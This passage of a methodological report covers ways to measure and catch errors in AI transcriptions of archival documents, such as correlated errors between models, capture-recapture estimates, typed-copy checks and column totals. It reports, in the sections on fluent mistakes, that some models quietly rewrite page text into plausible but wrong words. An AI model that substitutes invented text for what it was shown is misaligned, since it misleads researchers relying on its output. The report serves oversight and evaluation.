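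### Scoring agreement with Consensus Entropy

A large collection may produce more differences than anyone can settle, so an overseer might want a score showing which pages to look at first. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus Entropy*, propose one based on how closely several models agree. (They are not the team that worked on medieval court records.) For two readings $A$ and $B$, the distance is

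$$d(A,B) = \frac{\text{minimum edit distance between } A \text{ and } B}{\text{length of the longer reading}}$$

"Vetos" and "Votes" differ in two of their five letters, so their distance is 0.4. If one model reads "Vetos" and two read "Votes", the three pairs have distances of 0.4, 0.4 and 0, and the average is about 0.27. If all three read "Votes", the average is 0, just as it would be if all three had read the word correctly.

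Zhang and colleagues convert such comparisons into an entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of values is. Higher scores are meant to indicate more disagreement, but the formula in their main text doesn't quite work that way. In their example, three readings of a word, one with a wrong letter, score 1.09. By the same calculation, three identical readings would score 1.10, even though they agree completely. Anyone borrowing the idea could use the average distance directly.

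Like CER, a score for a whole page does not show which words were misread. An overseer can use the score to choose which pages to check, but still needs a list of differences to find the misread words.

The obvious alternative is to show a model the image and the transcription and ask it for a grade. Zhang and colleagues compared this approach with Consensus Entropy on 1,000 pages that people had graded. In both, a second model, Qwen2-VL-72B, was given the image of each page. As a judge, it graded the existing transcription. For Consensus Entropy, it made its own transcription, which software compared with the existing one. The scores below are F1 scores out of 100, which are higher when a method finds more of the pages that belong in each grade and puts fewer others there.

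| Human grade | Pages | Model as judge | Consensus Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 507 | 72.3 | 66.1 |
| Good | 305 | 23.0 | 40.1 |
| Fair | 84 | 11.4 | 28.5 |
| Poor | 104 | 52.8 | 69.6 |
| Overall | 1,000 | 39.8 | 51.0 |

On every group of pages except the excellent ones, comparing two readings worked better than asking for a grade. One plausible reason is that the judge has a proposed reading in view while looking at the image.

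The paper's headline result, a 42% improvement, comes from the weakest of the three judges. With GPT-4o, the overall score rose 20%, from 40.0 to 48.0. The overall scores also weight each grade equally, although half the pages were graded excellent. Weighting by page count would shrink the gap in the table from 11 points to about 5. An overseer using a strong model on legible documents would mostly have pages in the top grade, where the judge did better.

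*OCR-Quality* (Zhang, 2025) describes its test pages as modern academic papers, textbooks and e-books, mostly in Chinese and English, which are far from archival sources. Only one person graded each page, so nobody knows how often a second grader would have agreed. The grades were also broad. A page with small mistakes that did not affect understanding counted as good, and a grader skimming for sense could easily miss a wrong word that fit the sentence. All the transcriptions came from Qwen2.5-VL-72B, and two of the three comparison models were older Qwen models, which may have made some of the same mistakes.

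When models disagree strongly, the full system sends the image and all their readings to a more powerful model. For archival work, sending them to a person would be safer, given what happened when Humphries let recent models correct one another.

Models can also appear to disagree because they answer in different styles. In a separate test of short questions about text in images, most models gave a receipt's total as "11.90", while GPT-4o put the same figure in a full sentence. Removing the extra words made agreement a better sign that an answer was correct. Among the answers with the closest agreement, the share that GPT-4o got right rose from 84% to 93%. The other 7% were wrong even though another model had given nearly the same answer.

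## How often are AI models wrong together?

AI models make the same mistakes far more often than they would if their errors were independent. In Humphries's test on English handwriting, all three models got the same 33 words wrong, while independent errors would have produced about 0.03 such words. Researchers have found similar overlap in other tasks, mostly question answering, where it tends to be greater among more accurate models. An overseer can use agreement between models to decide which words to check first, but can't multiply the models' error rates to estimate how many errors remain.

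### Multiplying error rates

Suppose one model misreads a proportion $p$ of the words on a page and another misreads a proportion $q$. If their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one doesn't change the chance that the other misreads the same word, both misread the same word at a rate of $pq$. With error rates of 10% and 5%, that is 0.5%, or one word in 200.

Without independence, the joint rate can be as high as the smaller of $p$ and $q$, which here is 5%. This happens when the weaker model also misreads every word that the better model misreads. The same two error rates therefore allow a tenfold difference in shared errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give this example and split the joint rate into two parts:

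$$P(\text{both wrong}) = pq + \rho\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the two models' errors. It is zero if the errors are independent and rises as more of them fall on the same words.

Yi's Double Triangle method estimates how often two models are wrong together by multiplying their error rates. On the printed test page, Claude's word error rate was 8.7% and Qwen's was 4.4%, which gives 0.4%. Yi treats this as the most that could go undetected, or fewer than one accepted field in 250. Yi considers this cautious because two models that err independently would often write different wrong words, which would reveal the error. But 0.4% is a limit only if the errors are independent. If they aren't, the limit is the smaller error rate, 4.4%, or about one word in 23. The limit for fields is probably higher still, because a field such as an address contains several words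 and any of them could be wrong.

One page is too small a sample to show which figure is closer. It had about 380 fields, so a rate of 0.4% would mean one or two fields that both models got wrong. Claude and Qwen are known to have made one identical error, "Taitbout". Yi acknowledges that unclear print can lead every reader to the same mistake, which comparing readers can't detect.

### Three models on the same handwriting

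Humphries's counts provide a better test because he had a reference transcription for all fifty pages. Gemini 3 Pro got 139 of 10,060 words wrong, or about 1.4%. If the other two models had the same error rate and all three erred independently, the expected number of words wrong in all three would be

$$10{,}060 \times 0.0138^3 \approx 0.03$$

The actual number, 33, is more than a thousand times as high.

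The models' error rates were not equal, but assuming they were hardly affects the result. In replies to readers on Generative History, Humphries gives Gemini 3.5 Flash an error rate of 2.58% and says that Claude Opus 4.7 did worse. Even if Opus had misread one word in ten, independent errors would have overlapped in all three transcriptions on only about 0.4 words. They would have overlapped on 33 only if Flash and Opus had each misread nearly half of all the words.

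The replies also break down the results by model, which the post itself does not:

| Models compared with Gemini 3 Pro | Words flagged | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 211 | 74 | 65 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | about 280 | 89 | 50 |
| Both | 374 | 106 | 33 |
| Both, plus GPT-5.5 | about 800 | about 121 | about 18 |

Flash made the same mistake as Gemini on 65 of the 139 words that Gemini got wrong. If the two models' errors were independent, Flash would have misread about four of those words, given its own error rate. Gorbett and colleagues' formula gives a correlation of about 0.33, or more if the models also misread some of the same words differently.

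Flash and Opus also tended to repeat the same errors. If Opus had been no more likely to repeat an error when Flash did, about 23 errors would have appeared in all three transcriptions instead of 33.

### Tests on other tasks

The larger studies of shared errors used multiple-choice questions and similar tasks, not handwriting. Their percentages don't carry over to transcription, because a multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers, while a model can misread a word in many ways. The studies are more useful for showing which kinds of models tend to share errors.

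*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On 14,042 four-option questions, pairs drawn from 71 models did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On a second set of questions, mostly with ten options, pairs drawn from 349 models did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

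Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. A Google model and a model from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer to more than 99% of the questions they both missed.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. They adjusted for the fact that accurate models often agree simply because both are right. For example, Gemini and Flash agreed on 97.9% of the words in Humphries's test, but two models with their error rates would agree on about 96.1% even if their errors were independent. In its simplest form, the adjusted measure is

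$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

This measure is 0 for models with independent errors and 1 for models that always give the same answer. For Gemini and Flash it is nearly 0.5, which is much less reassuring than the 97.9% figure.

More accurate models can share fewer errors in total even when their errors are more strongly correlated. Suppose two models each misread 10% of words, with a correlation of 0.3. By Gorbett and colleagues' formula, both are wrong on 3.7% of words. Two better models that each misread 2%, with a correlation of 0.6, are both wrong on only 1.2%. If the models in each pair make the same misreading whenever both are wrong, comparing their readings misses 37% of each model's errors in the first pair and 61% in the better pair. Switching to the better pair cuts shared errors to a third but disagreements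 to an eighth, so an overseer who sees far fewer disagreements may overestimate how much the hidden errors have fallen.

Two audits from 2026 found shared errors in more recent models. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 14 questions they both missed, compared with about five expected by chance. GPT-4.1's overlap with Claude Haiku 4.5 was similar, but its overlap with Claude Opus 4.7 was weaker and could have been chance. The numbers are small, and Ding calls the comparison exploratory.

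In the main experiment, Ding asked the same model each question 50 times. When GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, that answer was wrong in 48% of cases. A model's consistency across repeated runs is therefore poor evidence that its answer is right.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The strongest models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Z.AI answered more similarly to one another than some models from the same company did.

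Some of these shared mistakes may be errors in the answer key. On one question in Ding's comparison, all four models chose the same option, but the key listed a different one. Manrique and colleagues found a misprinted option in one of their hardest questions. A reference transcription may also be wrong when every model differs from it in the same way.

Shared errors also distort scores when one model's output is the reference for scoring another. Kim and colleagues found that this made weaker models look more accurate than they were. An overseer who scores a weaker model against a stronger model's transcription should expect the same bias.

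### How many independent votes a panel is worth

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much shared errors weaken a majority vote. Nine models from seven companies read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first supported the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority answer of 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A formula from survey statistics converts this into an effective number of independent votes:

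$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\rho}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.39} \approx 2.2$$

Here $k$ is the number of models and $\bar{\rho}$ is the average correlation. The nine votes were equivalent to about two independent votes, and with this much correlation a very large panel would be equivalent to at most about 2.6. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

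When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. People disagreed about many of these sentences, so the error rate should be lower for clearly written words. But even on the questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes.

*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online products, found that 21 combinations of models and prompts were worth about 2.6 independent votes. The average correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. Kohli found a much smaller difference, 0.44 against 0.39. One likely reason is that *SynthAVE*'s within-family pairs include the same model with different prompts.

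Shared errors are a bigger problem for majority votes than for Humphries's method, where a person looks at every disagreement. In the Colombian law test, a majority vote of the 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best model's 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer. A reviewer could have picked out those answers, but would have had to check at least two thirds of the questions, because the models disagreed on that many.

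### Estimating how many errors two proofreaders missed

An older method uses the overlap between two proofreaders' findings to estimate how many errors neither found. The mathematician George Pólya proposed it in 1975, and Klazar (2026), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, sets out the argument. Suppose a text contains $e$ errors. One proofreader finds each error with probability $p$ and the other with probability $q$, so they find about $a = pe$ and $b = qe$ errors. If they work independently, the number they both find is about $c = pqe$. The unknown probabilities then cancel out:

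$$\frac{ab}{c} \approx \frac{pe \times qe}{pqe} = e$$

If the first proofreader finds 30 errors, the second finds 24, and 20 of those errors were found by both, the estimated total is $30 \times 24 / 20 = 36$. Together they have found $30 + 24 - 20 = 34$ different errors, so about two remain.

With counts this small, the estimate is rough. If the proofreaders had found 18 errors in common, the estimated total would be 40, with four errors still unfound instead of two. Klazar proves that the estimate becomes more accurate relative to the true total as the number of errors grows, provided the proofreaders are independent.

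Ecologists use the same reasoning, called *capture-recapture*, to estimate animal populations. Gadrich and Katriel (2017), in *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection*, explain that a single inspector's count is not enough because a low count could mean either that there are few defects or that the inspector misses most of them.

The estimate is too low if the proofreaders tend to miss the same errors. Suppose the text also contains ten errors like "Votes" for "Vetos" that neither proofreader notices. The counts are still 30, 24 and 20, so the estimate is still 36, but the text contains 46 errors, 12 of which neither found. More generally, if errors that are hard for one proofreader to find are also hard for the other, the overlap $c$ is larger than $pqe$, and dividing by it makes the estimated total too small.

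Humphries's counts make it possible to compare the estimate with a known total. Flash and Opus can stand in for two proofreaders of Gemini's transcription who find an error whenever they read a misread word differently. Flash found 74 errors and Opus found 89. Together they found 106, so 57 were the same. Pólya's formula gives

$$\frac{74 \times 89}{57} \approx 116$$

This suggests that about ten errors remained, but there were actually 33. GPT-5.5 alone then exposed 15 of them.

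An overseer with only two transcriptions can't use the formula, because it requires the number of errors that two readers both found in the same text. Collating the transcriptions is only one search for errors, so there is no second set of findings to compare. Identical errors in the two transcriptions produce no difference, so no count includes them.

Gadrich and Katriel offer a method for two inspectors who report how many defects they found in each item, but not which ones. They estimate the overlap from how closely the two counts rise and fall together across many items. This would be risky for archival pages because both counts also rise on pages that are harder to read, which would inflate the estimated overlap. If half the pages averaged five errors and half averaged 15, the method would estimate about three errors per page instead of ten.

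### Finding readers that make different mistakes

The simplest remedy is to compare models from different companies. In Humphries's test, Claude exposed 64% of Gemini 3 Pro's errors, while Flash, which is from the same company as Gemini 3 Pro, exposed 53%. Some of Claude's advantage may come from being less accurate, since it also raised about 70 more flags than Flash.

Gorbett and colleagues found a smaller benefit when they tested 15 models on true and false statements. They determined whether each model judged a statement true from its answers and from its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. With one method of reading the activations, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share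 rose slightly.

Individual pairs varied far more, from 0.5% to 29%. In Kohli's panel, the three pairs with the most similar errors all came from different companies, and the most similar pair was a Claude model and a Gemini model. An overseer should therefore compare candidate models on a few carefully transcribed pages instead of assuming that different companies' models will make different mistakes.

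Adding more models helps less each time. In Humphries's test, adding GPT-5.5 exposed 15 more errors, but a person would have had to check over 400 more words to find them, or about 28 words per error. Humphries decided the extra checking wasn't worth it because the remaining errors were minor. It would still be about ten times as efficient as checking random words in the text the models agreed on, where about one word in 290 was wrong. A project that depends on exact dates might reasonably do the extra checking.

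Software that recognises letters mainly by their shape should share fewer errors with a language model than another language model would. Gardella and colleagues note that common tests of text recognition mostly use clean, modern documents. Higher scores on these tests may partly reflect better guesses from context rather than more accurate reading of unclear text. Shape-based software relies less on such guesses, so it should be less likely to change "Mooss" to "Moose".

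However, such software often makes many more errors. Yi suggests pairing a language model with conventional OCR, but did not test this because the OCR output was too noisy in pilot runs. Transkribus's general model got about one word in five wrong in the 2024 handwriting test. At that rate, it would flag roughly 2,000 words on Humphries's fifty pages instead of 374. *Error Patterns in Historical OCR* adds that one mistake by shape-based software can lead to others along a long or damaged line, so a single bad line could produce many flags.

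A project could limit the comparison to names, dates and numbers, or train the software on pages in the same handwriting. None of these studies measured how many shared errors this would expose. Running such software on the pages with Humphries's 33 shared errors would be a good first test.

A person can also check a random sample of the text on which the models agree, to estimate how often the models share an error without assuming that their errors are independent. The sample has to be random because a fluent wrong word can appear in a passage that looks sound. The person should transcribe the image before seeing the models' version, so that it doesn't influence their reading.

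People's errors may also overlap less than models' do. Kohli estimates that ten people would be worth four to six independent votes on the sentence tasks, though this estimate comes from pooled answers, not actual panels. But people can share a model's mistake when the page is unclear, as happened with the faint accent on "Douvillé".

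## How can reading errors be measured when no correct text exists?

Some archives contain material for testing a transcription. A file may hold both an author's manuscript and a typed copy of it, and a table may give the total of each column. On the Tsiolkovsky papers, comparing machine readings of manuscripts and typed copies gave an estimate of word accuracy within one percentage point of the figure measured against printed editions, although only two files allowed that check. Older methods score how plausible a text looks. They suit software that turns misread letters into nonsense, but they give good scores to fluent text that a language model has made up.

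### Scoring a text for plausibility

Ströbel, Clematide and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of HTR models without Ground Truth Material*, wanted to pick the best of more than thirty handwriting models without a correct text. Their material was the correspondence of Heinrich Bullinger, a 16th-century church leader in Zurich, which included about 3,000 letters with no transcription. They tried three kinds of score:

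- The *token ratio* is the share of words in the output that also occur in a large collection of Latin text.
- The *n-gram ratio* is the same measure for short sequences of letters.
- *Perplexity* measures how improbable a language model finds the text.

For a text of $N$ words, where the language model gives word $w_i$ the probability $P(w_i)$ in its context,

$$\text{perplexity} = 2^{H}, \qquad H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2 P(w_i)$$

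If every word had a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity would be 50. Lower scores are meant to indicate better transcriptions.

The team then transcribed 825 lines by hand to see whether the scores ranked the models in the same order as their real error rates. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and close to 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.95 for the token ratio, 0.97 for seven-letter sequences and 0.65 for the perplexity of a simple language model. A variant of perplexity that used BERT, a larger language model, reached 0.90.

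These are strong results, but the models were all of one type and varied widely in quality, with character error rates from under 3% to 39% on one set of pages. Models of this type often produce non-words, so the worse ones would have produced more words that weren't in the Latin collection.

Large projects still use such scores for sorting. *Common Corpus* (2025) describes OCRoscope, a program that cuts a text into short pieces and counts how many a language detector fails to recognise. It can find pages of gibberish among millions with little computation. In *A Survey of OCR Evaluation Methods and Metrics*, Beyene and Dancy (2026) describe their own measure for archives without ground truth, which scores a text partly on coherent meaning and repetition. It should catch a model that keeps repeating one line, but not one that swaps names.

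### Why fluent mistakes score well

None of the scores Ströbel and colleagues tested uses the page image. If the page has the old spelling "Vetos" and a transcription has "Votes", a dictionary check could give the misreading a better score, because "Votes" is in any English dictionary and "Vetos" may not be. Perplexity could also favor the misreading. If a language model assigns "Votes" 32 times the probability of "Vetos" in a 20-word passage, and the other words are equally probable either way, the correct transcription has a perplexity $2^{5/20} \approx 1.19$ times as high, which is a worse score.

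Zhang and colleagues' recognition software correctly read the Latin word *ea* in their medieval court records, where it is especially clear. Gemini, correcting the text without the image, changed it to *eam*. Gemini's corrections lowered the word error rate in 19 of 20 test cases but raised it from 14% to 19% in the other. A plausibility score would be a poor way to find the case that got worse, because Gemini corrects a text by making it more plausible.

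*Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (Lee, Ak and colleagues, 2026) tested this habit by scrambling some of the words in modern web text, such as "problem" to "prbolem", and giving models clear page images of the result. Some models restored the ordinary spelling. This accounted for 59% of olmOCR-2's errors on scrambled English words and 27% of Qwen3.5-4B's, but none of the errors by Gemini 3 Flash or two traditional OCR programs. Because the restored spellings are real words, a dictionary check would favor the models that rewrote the most.

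Old printed books show a similar pattern. *Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026) compared five vision-language models with two traditional programs on editions in Ancient Greek and Arabic. On Greek, the best vision-language model matched the best traditional program, with a median character error rate of 4.1%. But the vision-language models more often replaced a misread word with another real word, so a dictionary would catch fewer of their errors.

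A dictionary of old spellings would help with "Vetos", but models can also make a text look too old. *Evaluating LLMs for Historical Document OCR* (Levchenko, 2025) tested twelve models on Russian books printed between 1750 and 1800. Some inserted letters that Peter the Great's reforms had already removed from this kind of type, and GPT-4o did so in 59% of files. A word list that included medieval spellings might accept these errors.

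Plausibility is also a weak guide to individual lines. *Beyond Recognition* (2026) used software to propose several readings for each of 250 lines from Arabic manuscripts. Always choosing the most accurate one would have cut the character error rate by 2.15 percentage points. A program that chose with the help of language-model scores cut it by only 0.08 points.

### Comparing a manuscript with its typed copy

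In *A machine-readable catalogue of the Tsiolkovsky papers*, Vladimir Beskorovainyi describes a measure that does depend on what is on the page. Authors of the typewriter era often had their manuscripts typed, and archives often keep both versions in one file. The method has three steps:

1. A model transcribes every page in the file, handwritten and typed.
2. For each handwritten page, software finds the typed page with the most similar text, and keeps the pair if the similarity passes a low threshold.
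3. The software counts the share of words on which the two transcriptions agree.

When a handwritten document also has a typed version, the typed version can stand in for a reference transcription, because models read typing much better than handwriting. If the presidential letter had a typed copy, the word "Vetos" would be clear there, and misreading the manuscript as "Votes" would create a mismatch between the two transcriptions. Comparing two models' readings of the manuscript might not reveal the error, because both could misread the same ambiguous handwriting.

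Suppose the model reads a share $a$ of the handwritten words correctly and a share $b$ of the typed ones. If the errors are independent, the two transcriptions agree on about $ab$ of the words. On one typed letter in the archive, $b$ was 91.7%, so agreement should be slightly lower than $a$, the accuracy on handwriting.

The archive yielded 1,759 pairs of transcriptions from 224 files. The two transcriptions of a handwritten page agreed on a median of 37% of words, and the longest run of identical words had a median length of ten. Gemini 3 Pro did far better on Humphries's English letters, so an overseer who relied on published results for other collections would have badly misjudged this archive.

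Two files also had a published edition, which allowed Beskorovainyi to check the estimate on 55 pairs:

| Transcriptions compared | Median share of words that match |
|---|---|
| Manuscript and typed copy (the estimate) | 35% |
| Manuscript and printed edition (the measured accuracy) | 34% |
| Typed copy and printed edition | 87% |

The estimate was therefore close on average, but it was less good at ranking pages from best read to worst, with a rank correlation of 0.67. Beskorovainyi attributes this to editors having modernised or revised some of the printed text, so that it differs from the archive's version. Where an editor rewrote a sentence, a perfect reading of the manuscript counts as wrong against the edition but still agrees with the typed copy. The page's measured accuracy falls for reasons unrelated to the handwriting, and the page is ranked too low.

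Beskorovainyi removed such pages by requiring the typed transcription to match the edition on at least 85% of words. The correlation rose to 0.92 on the 32 remaining pairs, and to 0.97 on the 17 pairs that matched on more than 90%.

The explanation is reasonable, but the filter can't distinguish a revised edition from a badly read typescript. A faint carbon copy could also fall below 85%, and the method would fail on that page. The 0.92 therefore measures how well the method works when the edition is faithful and the model has read the typed copy well. Nearly all the other files have no edition to show which typed pages the model has read well.

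### How far to trust the estimate

Two files by one writer are a small basis for conclusions about 224 files, and accuracy varied widely within the archive. The model got 73.7% of words right, after conversion to modern spelling, on a third handwritten text, the manuscript of an article printed in 1924. That is more than twice the median in the check.

A typed copy may also differ from the manuscript because the author revised the text in between. The method counts every revision as a reading error, which makes the model look less accurate than it is. This matters less when the typist worked directly from the manuscript. Beskorovainyi compared transcriptions of 17 files with printed editions. Ten files held the version that was printed, and their transcriptions matched the editions on 92.3% of characters. The other seven held drafts or working notes, and their transcriptions matched on only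 24%.

The software's method of selecting pairs can bias the result in both directions. If the model reads a page so badly that no typed page looks similar, the page never enters the calculation, which makes the median too high. The software also counts a page as handwritten only if the model marked enough of its words as uncertain. This excludes handwriting that the model read easily, but it would also exclude a page where the model invented fluent text and marked no words as uncertain. The 37% is therefore an estimate for the pairs the software found, not for all the handwriting in the archive.

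Lastly, the same process reads both pages, so it can make the same mistake twice. If it modernises a spelling in both the manuscript and the typed copy, the two transcriptions match despite the error.

Most of these problems matter less when comparing how well two models read, since both are tested on the same pages against the same typed copies. Beskorovainyi had a cheaper model reread 60 handwritten pages and could compare the results on 48 of them. The more expensive model was closer to the typed copy on 37 pages and further from it on 11, with a median advantage of 4.7 percentage points. An archive with typed copies could run this test before paying for a full transcription.

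### Two drafts and a page classifier

Tsiolkovsky left two versions of a work called *Spaceship*, and comparing them could show what he changed. Beskorovainyi's first attempt produced a table of 89 differences that looked convincing, but the software had matched 4 words of one version with 1,877 of the other and labelled the result a rewritten passage.

The reading error was too high for the comparison to work. The two versions had 19% of their words in common, but in one of the two files, the manuscript and typed transcriptions of a single page agreed on a median of only 32%. The tool no longer reports differences when agreement falls below the level measured for the file.

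The lower figure, 19% agreement, could come from almost identical versions or from quite different ones. The 32% comes from comparing handwriting with typing, which is easier to read. If both versions are handwritten and the model reads about 32% of the words correctly in each, two identical texts would match on only about 10% of words ($0.32^2$), assuming independent errors.

Matches are more reliable than differences, because two misreadings rarely produce the same long string of words. A search of the archive found 376 pairs of files that share a run of twelve words, and 353 of these pairs are catalogued under different titles.

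The project sent handwriting and typescript to different models, so it also needed software to tell them apart. The first version relied on how evenly the lines were spaced. It misclassified 29% of the pages, because neat handwriting can be as evenly spaced as typing. Beskorovainyi discovered this only when a transcription scored unexpectedly badly against a printed edition.

The second version measured how much the ink strokes along a line vary in length. Beskorovainyi set its threshold using 19 hand-labelled pages, and this version classified all 19 correctly. In a later check on 4,675 transcribed pages, its accuracy was about 80%, so roughly a fifth of the pages had gone to the less suitable model. For example, it had mistaken faded typescript for handwriting.

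The perfect first result is unlikely to be due to chance. A rule that is wrong on 20% of pages would get all 19 random pages right only about 1.4% of the time ($0.8^{19}$). Refitting the rule to the larger set barely moved the threshold, so a bad threshold wasn't the cause either. Most likely the 19 pages were easier to classify than the rest of the archive. A random audit sample would have been much more likely to include the difficult pages.

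### Totals printed in the document

Tables often contain their own check, because the figures in a column should add up to the total beneath it. Nearly all the evidence on this method comes from printed tables, but account books and registers also contain totals.

Suppose a candidate received 42, 17 and 30 votes in three townships, and the page gives a total of 89. The check catches some errors and misses others:

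| What went wrong | Figures in the output | Total in the output | Do they add up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software read 42 as 12 | 12, 17, 30 | 89 | No |
| The software skipped a row | 42, 30 | 89 | No |
| The printer got the total wrong | 42, 17, 30 | 98 | No |
| Two misreadings cancelled out | 12, 47, 30 | 89 | Yes |
| The software filed the column under another candidate | 42, 17, 30 | 89 | Yes |
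| The software read 42 as 12, then changed 30 to fit the total | 12, 17, 60 | 89 | Yes |

The last row shows why an assistant should never adjust a figure to make a column add up. The adjustment adds a second error and hides the first. Zhou and Snyder therefore let their software use the totals to accept or reject a column, but not to alter a digit. When a column doesn't add up, a second reader checks every figure against the page. If they all match, the software releases the column with a note that the printed arithmetic is wrong.

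They tried this on 2,201 columns of printed election returns from Wisconsin. The software accepted 2,042 columns, released 118 with a note and withheld 41. Official returns were available for 934 of the accepted totals and matched all but one. This is good evidence that the totals are correct, but two errors in the rows above could still cancel out.

The check works only if the software has read most of the table correctly. Zhou and Snyder ran four open-source OCR programs at various settings on three badly scanned pages from Iowa. Twenty-three columns of the output passed the check, and all 23 were wrong. When almost every column contains errors, the few that add up are likely to do so by coincidence.

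Long columns also fail more often, and a failure is harder to trace. Zhou and Snyder estimate 1.1 defects per 1,000 figures for general elections in Wisconsin. At that rate, about 2% of 20-row columns and about 10% of 100-row columns would fail. Finding the mistake in a 100-row column means looking through 100 figures, so subtotals within a column save a lot of work.

The share of checks passed differs from the share of figures read correctly, because one misread figure can make a whole sum fail. Aggarwal, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Information Extraction From Fiscal Documents Using LLMs*, used Gemini 2.5 Pro to extract tables from the printed 2020–21 budget of the Indian state of Karnataka. Of 2,311 checks, 1,952 (84%) passed. Among the sums, 80% passed. If each sum contained 20 figures and errors were independent, about 98.9% of the figures would be right. The software lists the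 page and row of each failure, so a person can go straight to it.

Aggarwal and colleagues also compared totals that appear in two tables, and these matched 96% of the time. This is like comparing a manuscript with its typed copy, because the software has to read the same information from two places.

Totals from outside the document can expose a column filed under the wrong heading. Bäcker-Peral, Meursault and Severen (2025), in *Can LLMs Credibly Transform the Creation of Panel Data*, extracted vehicle registrations from printed state reports, where one state might write "pleasure cars" and another "passenger cars". They checked whether they had matched these labels correctly by comparing their data with state totals published by the federal government. A column of trucks filed as cars would still add up, but it would not match the federal figure for cars.

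Letters offer few checks of this kind. A letter that gives both a weekday and a date allows a small test, because a misread date will usually fall on a different weekday from the one written.

### Words the model marks as doubtful

The instructions for the Tsiolkovsky transcription required the model to mark uncertain and unreadable words, and the finished corpus contains 299,939 such marks. The marks were a good way to distinguish typed pages, which had about 0.5 per hundred words, from handwritten pages, which had 3.9. Beskorovainyi used this difference to discover the page classifier's errors.

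The marks are much less useful for finding individual misreadings. On a typical handwritten page, about 63 of every 100 words did not match the typed copy, but the model marked only about four. Even if every mark were on a misread word, they would cover roughly one mismatch in sixteen, or somewhat more if some marks stand for several unreadable words. An overseer can still use the marks to decide which pages to check first.

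The count of marks was also inflated. On 236 scans the model repeated a line of markup up to 635 times, which added 6,189 false marks to the published total. Statistical checks missed this because so few scans were affected, and a person found it by opening a file. The software also counted the examples in the key at the top of each file, which added another 4,038 false marks.

Recognition software can also report a probability for each reading. *Digitizing Nepal's Written Heritage* (2025) describes a model for Old Nepali manuscripts and treats a reading as doubtful when the model's second choice was almost as probable as its first. This flagged 236 of the model's 941 errors, or a quarter. For 127 of those, the right answer was among the model's top three choices, so a reviewer could have picked it from a short list. The other 705 errors were not flagged because the model's first choice was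 clearly more probable than its second.

Karamolegkou and colleagues ran a more direct test on the Greek editions, comparing the probability a model gave to each piece of text with and without the page image. If a model makes up a word from its training alone, removing the image should make little difference to that word's probability. The plausible wrong words from olmOCR-2 depended less on the image than its ordinary misreadings, but for Qwen3-VL-8B the opposite was true. An overseer would have to test this signal on each model before using it. Gardella and colleagues suggest checking whether models give lower probabilities to the names they invent, which would be particularly useful for the Uruguayan files.

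### Published editions as tests

A printed edition can serve as a ready-made reference, but it may be in a model's training data. Humphries and colleagues found error rates several standard deviations lower on the well-known collections that Gemini 1.5 Pro often refused to transcribe than on the unpublished pages they used later. Someone who tests a model on famous letters could therefore greatly overestimate its accuracy on unknown ones.

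The refusals are an imperfect warning. A later version of Gemini sometimes refused to read an unpublished legal record from Montreal, apparently because the record's standard opening resembled records on a website. The other companies' models gave no such warning.

The safest test pages are ones that have never been online. Humphries's team keeps its fifty pages private so that they can be used to test future models. Levchenko built a test set of 1,029 pages from a limited-access library collection and kept them offline, but plans to release the transcriptions, which later models may then be trained on. The books were also in print in the 18th century, so some of their wording may already be online from other copies.

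The Tsiolkovsky check has the same weakness, because its printed texts came from Russian Wikisource, a free online library that is probably in many models' training data. Memorised text could have raised the scores for the typed copies, but it can't have helped much with the handwriting, since a model reproducing the edition from memory should have got far more than 34% of the words right.

One way to look for memorised text is to withhold the image, as Crosilla's team did. *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on questions about images without showing it the images. About 36% of its correct answers were to mathematics problems that already contained all the necessary numbers, so a correct answer without the image does not prove memorisation. An overseer could also give a model the opening words of a letter and ask it to continue. A correct account of an obscure quarrel would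 be strong evidence that the model knew the text, but a correct "your obedient servant" at the end would be no evidence, because it is a stock phrase. A wrong continuation would not rule out memorisation, because seeing the page might still prompt the model to recall the text.

A better test uses differences between the edition and the manuscript. If an editor cut a sentence or replaced a phrase, and the model's transcription follows the edition instead of the manuscript, the model is probably reproducing the edition from its training data. Differences in wording are better for this than differences in spelling, because a model may modernise a spelling even if it was never trained on the edition.

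## How many pages must a person check, and which ones?

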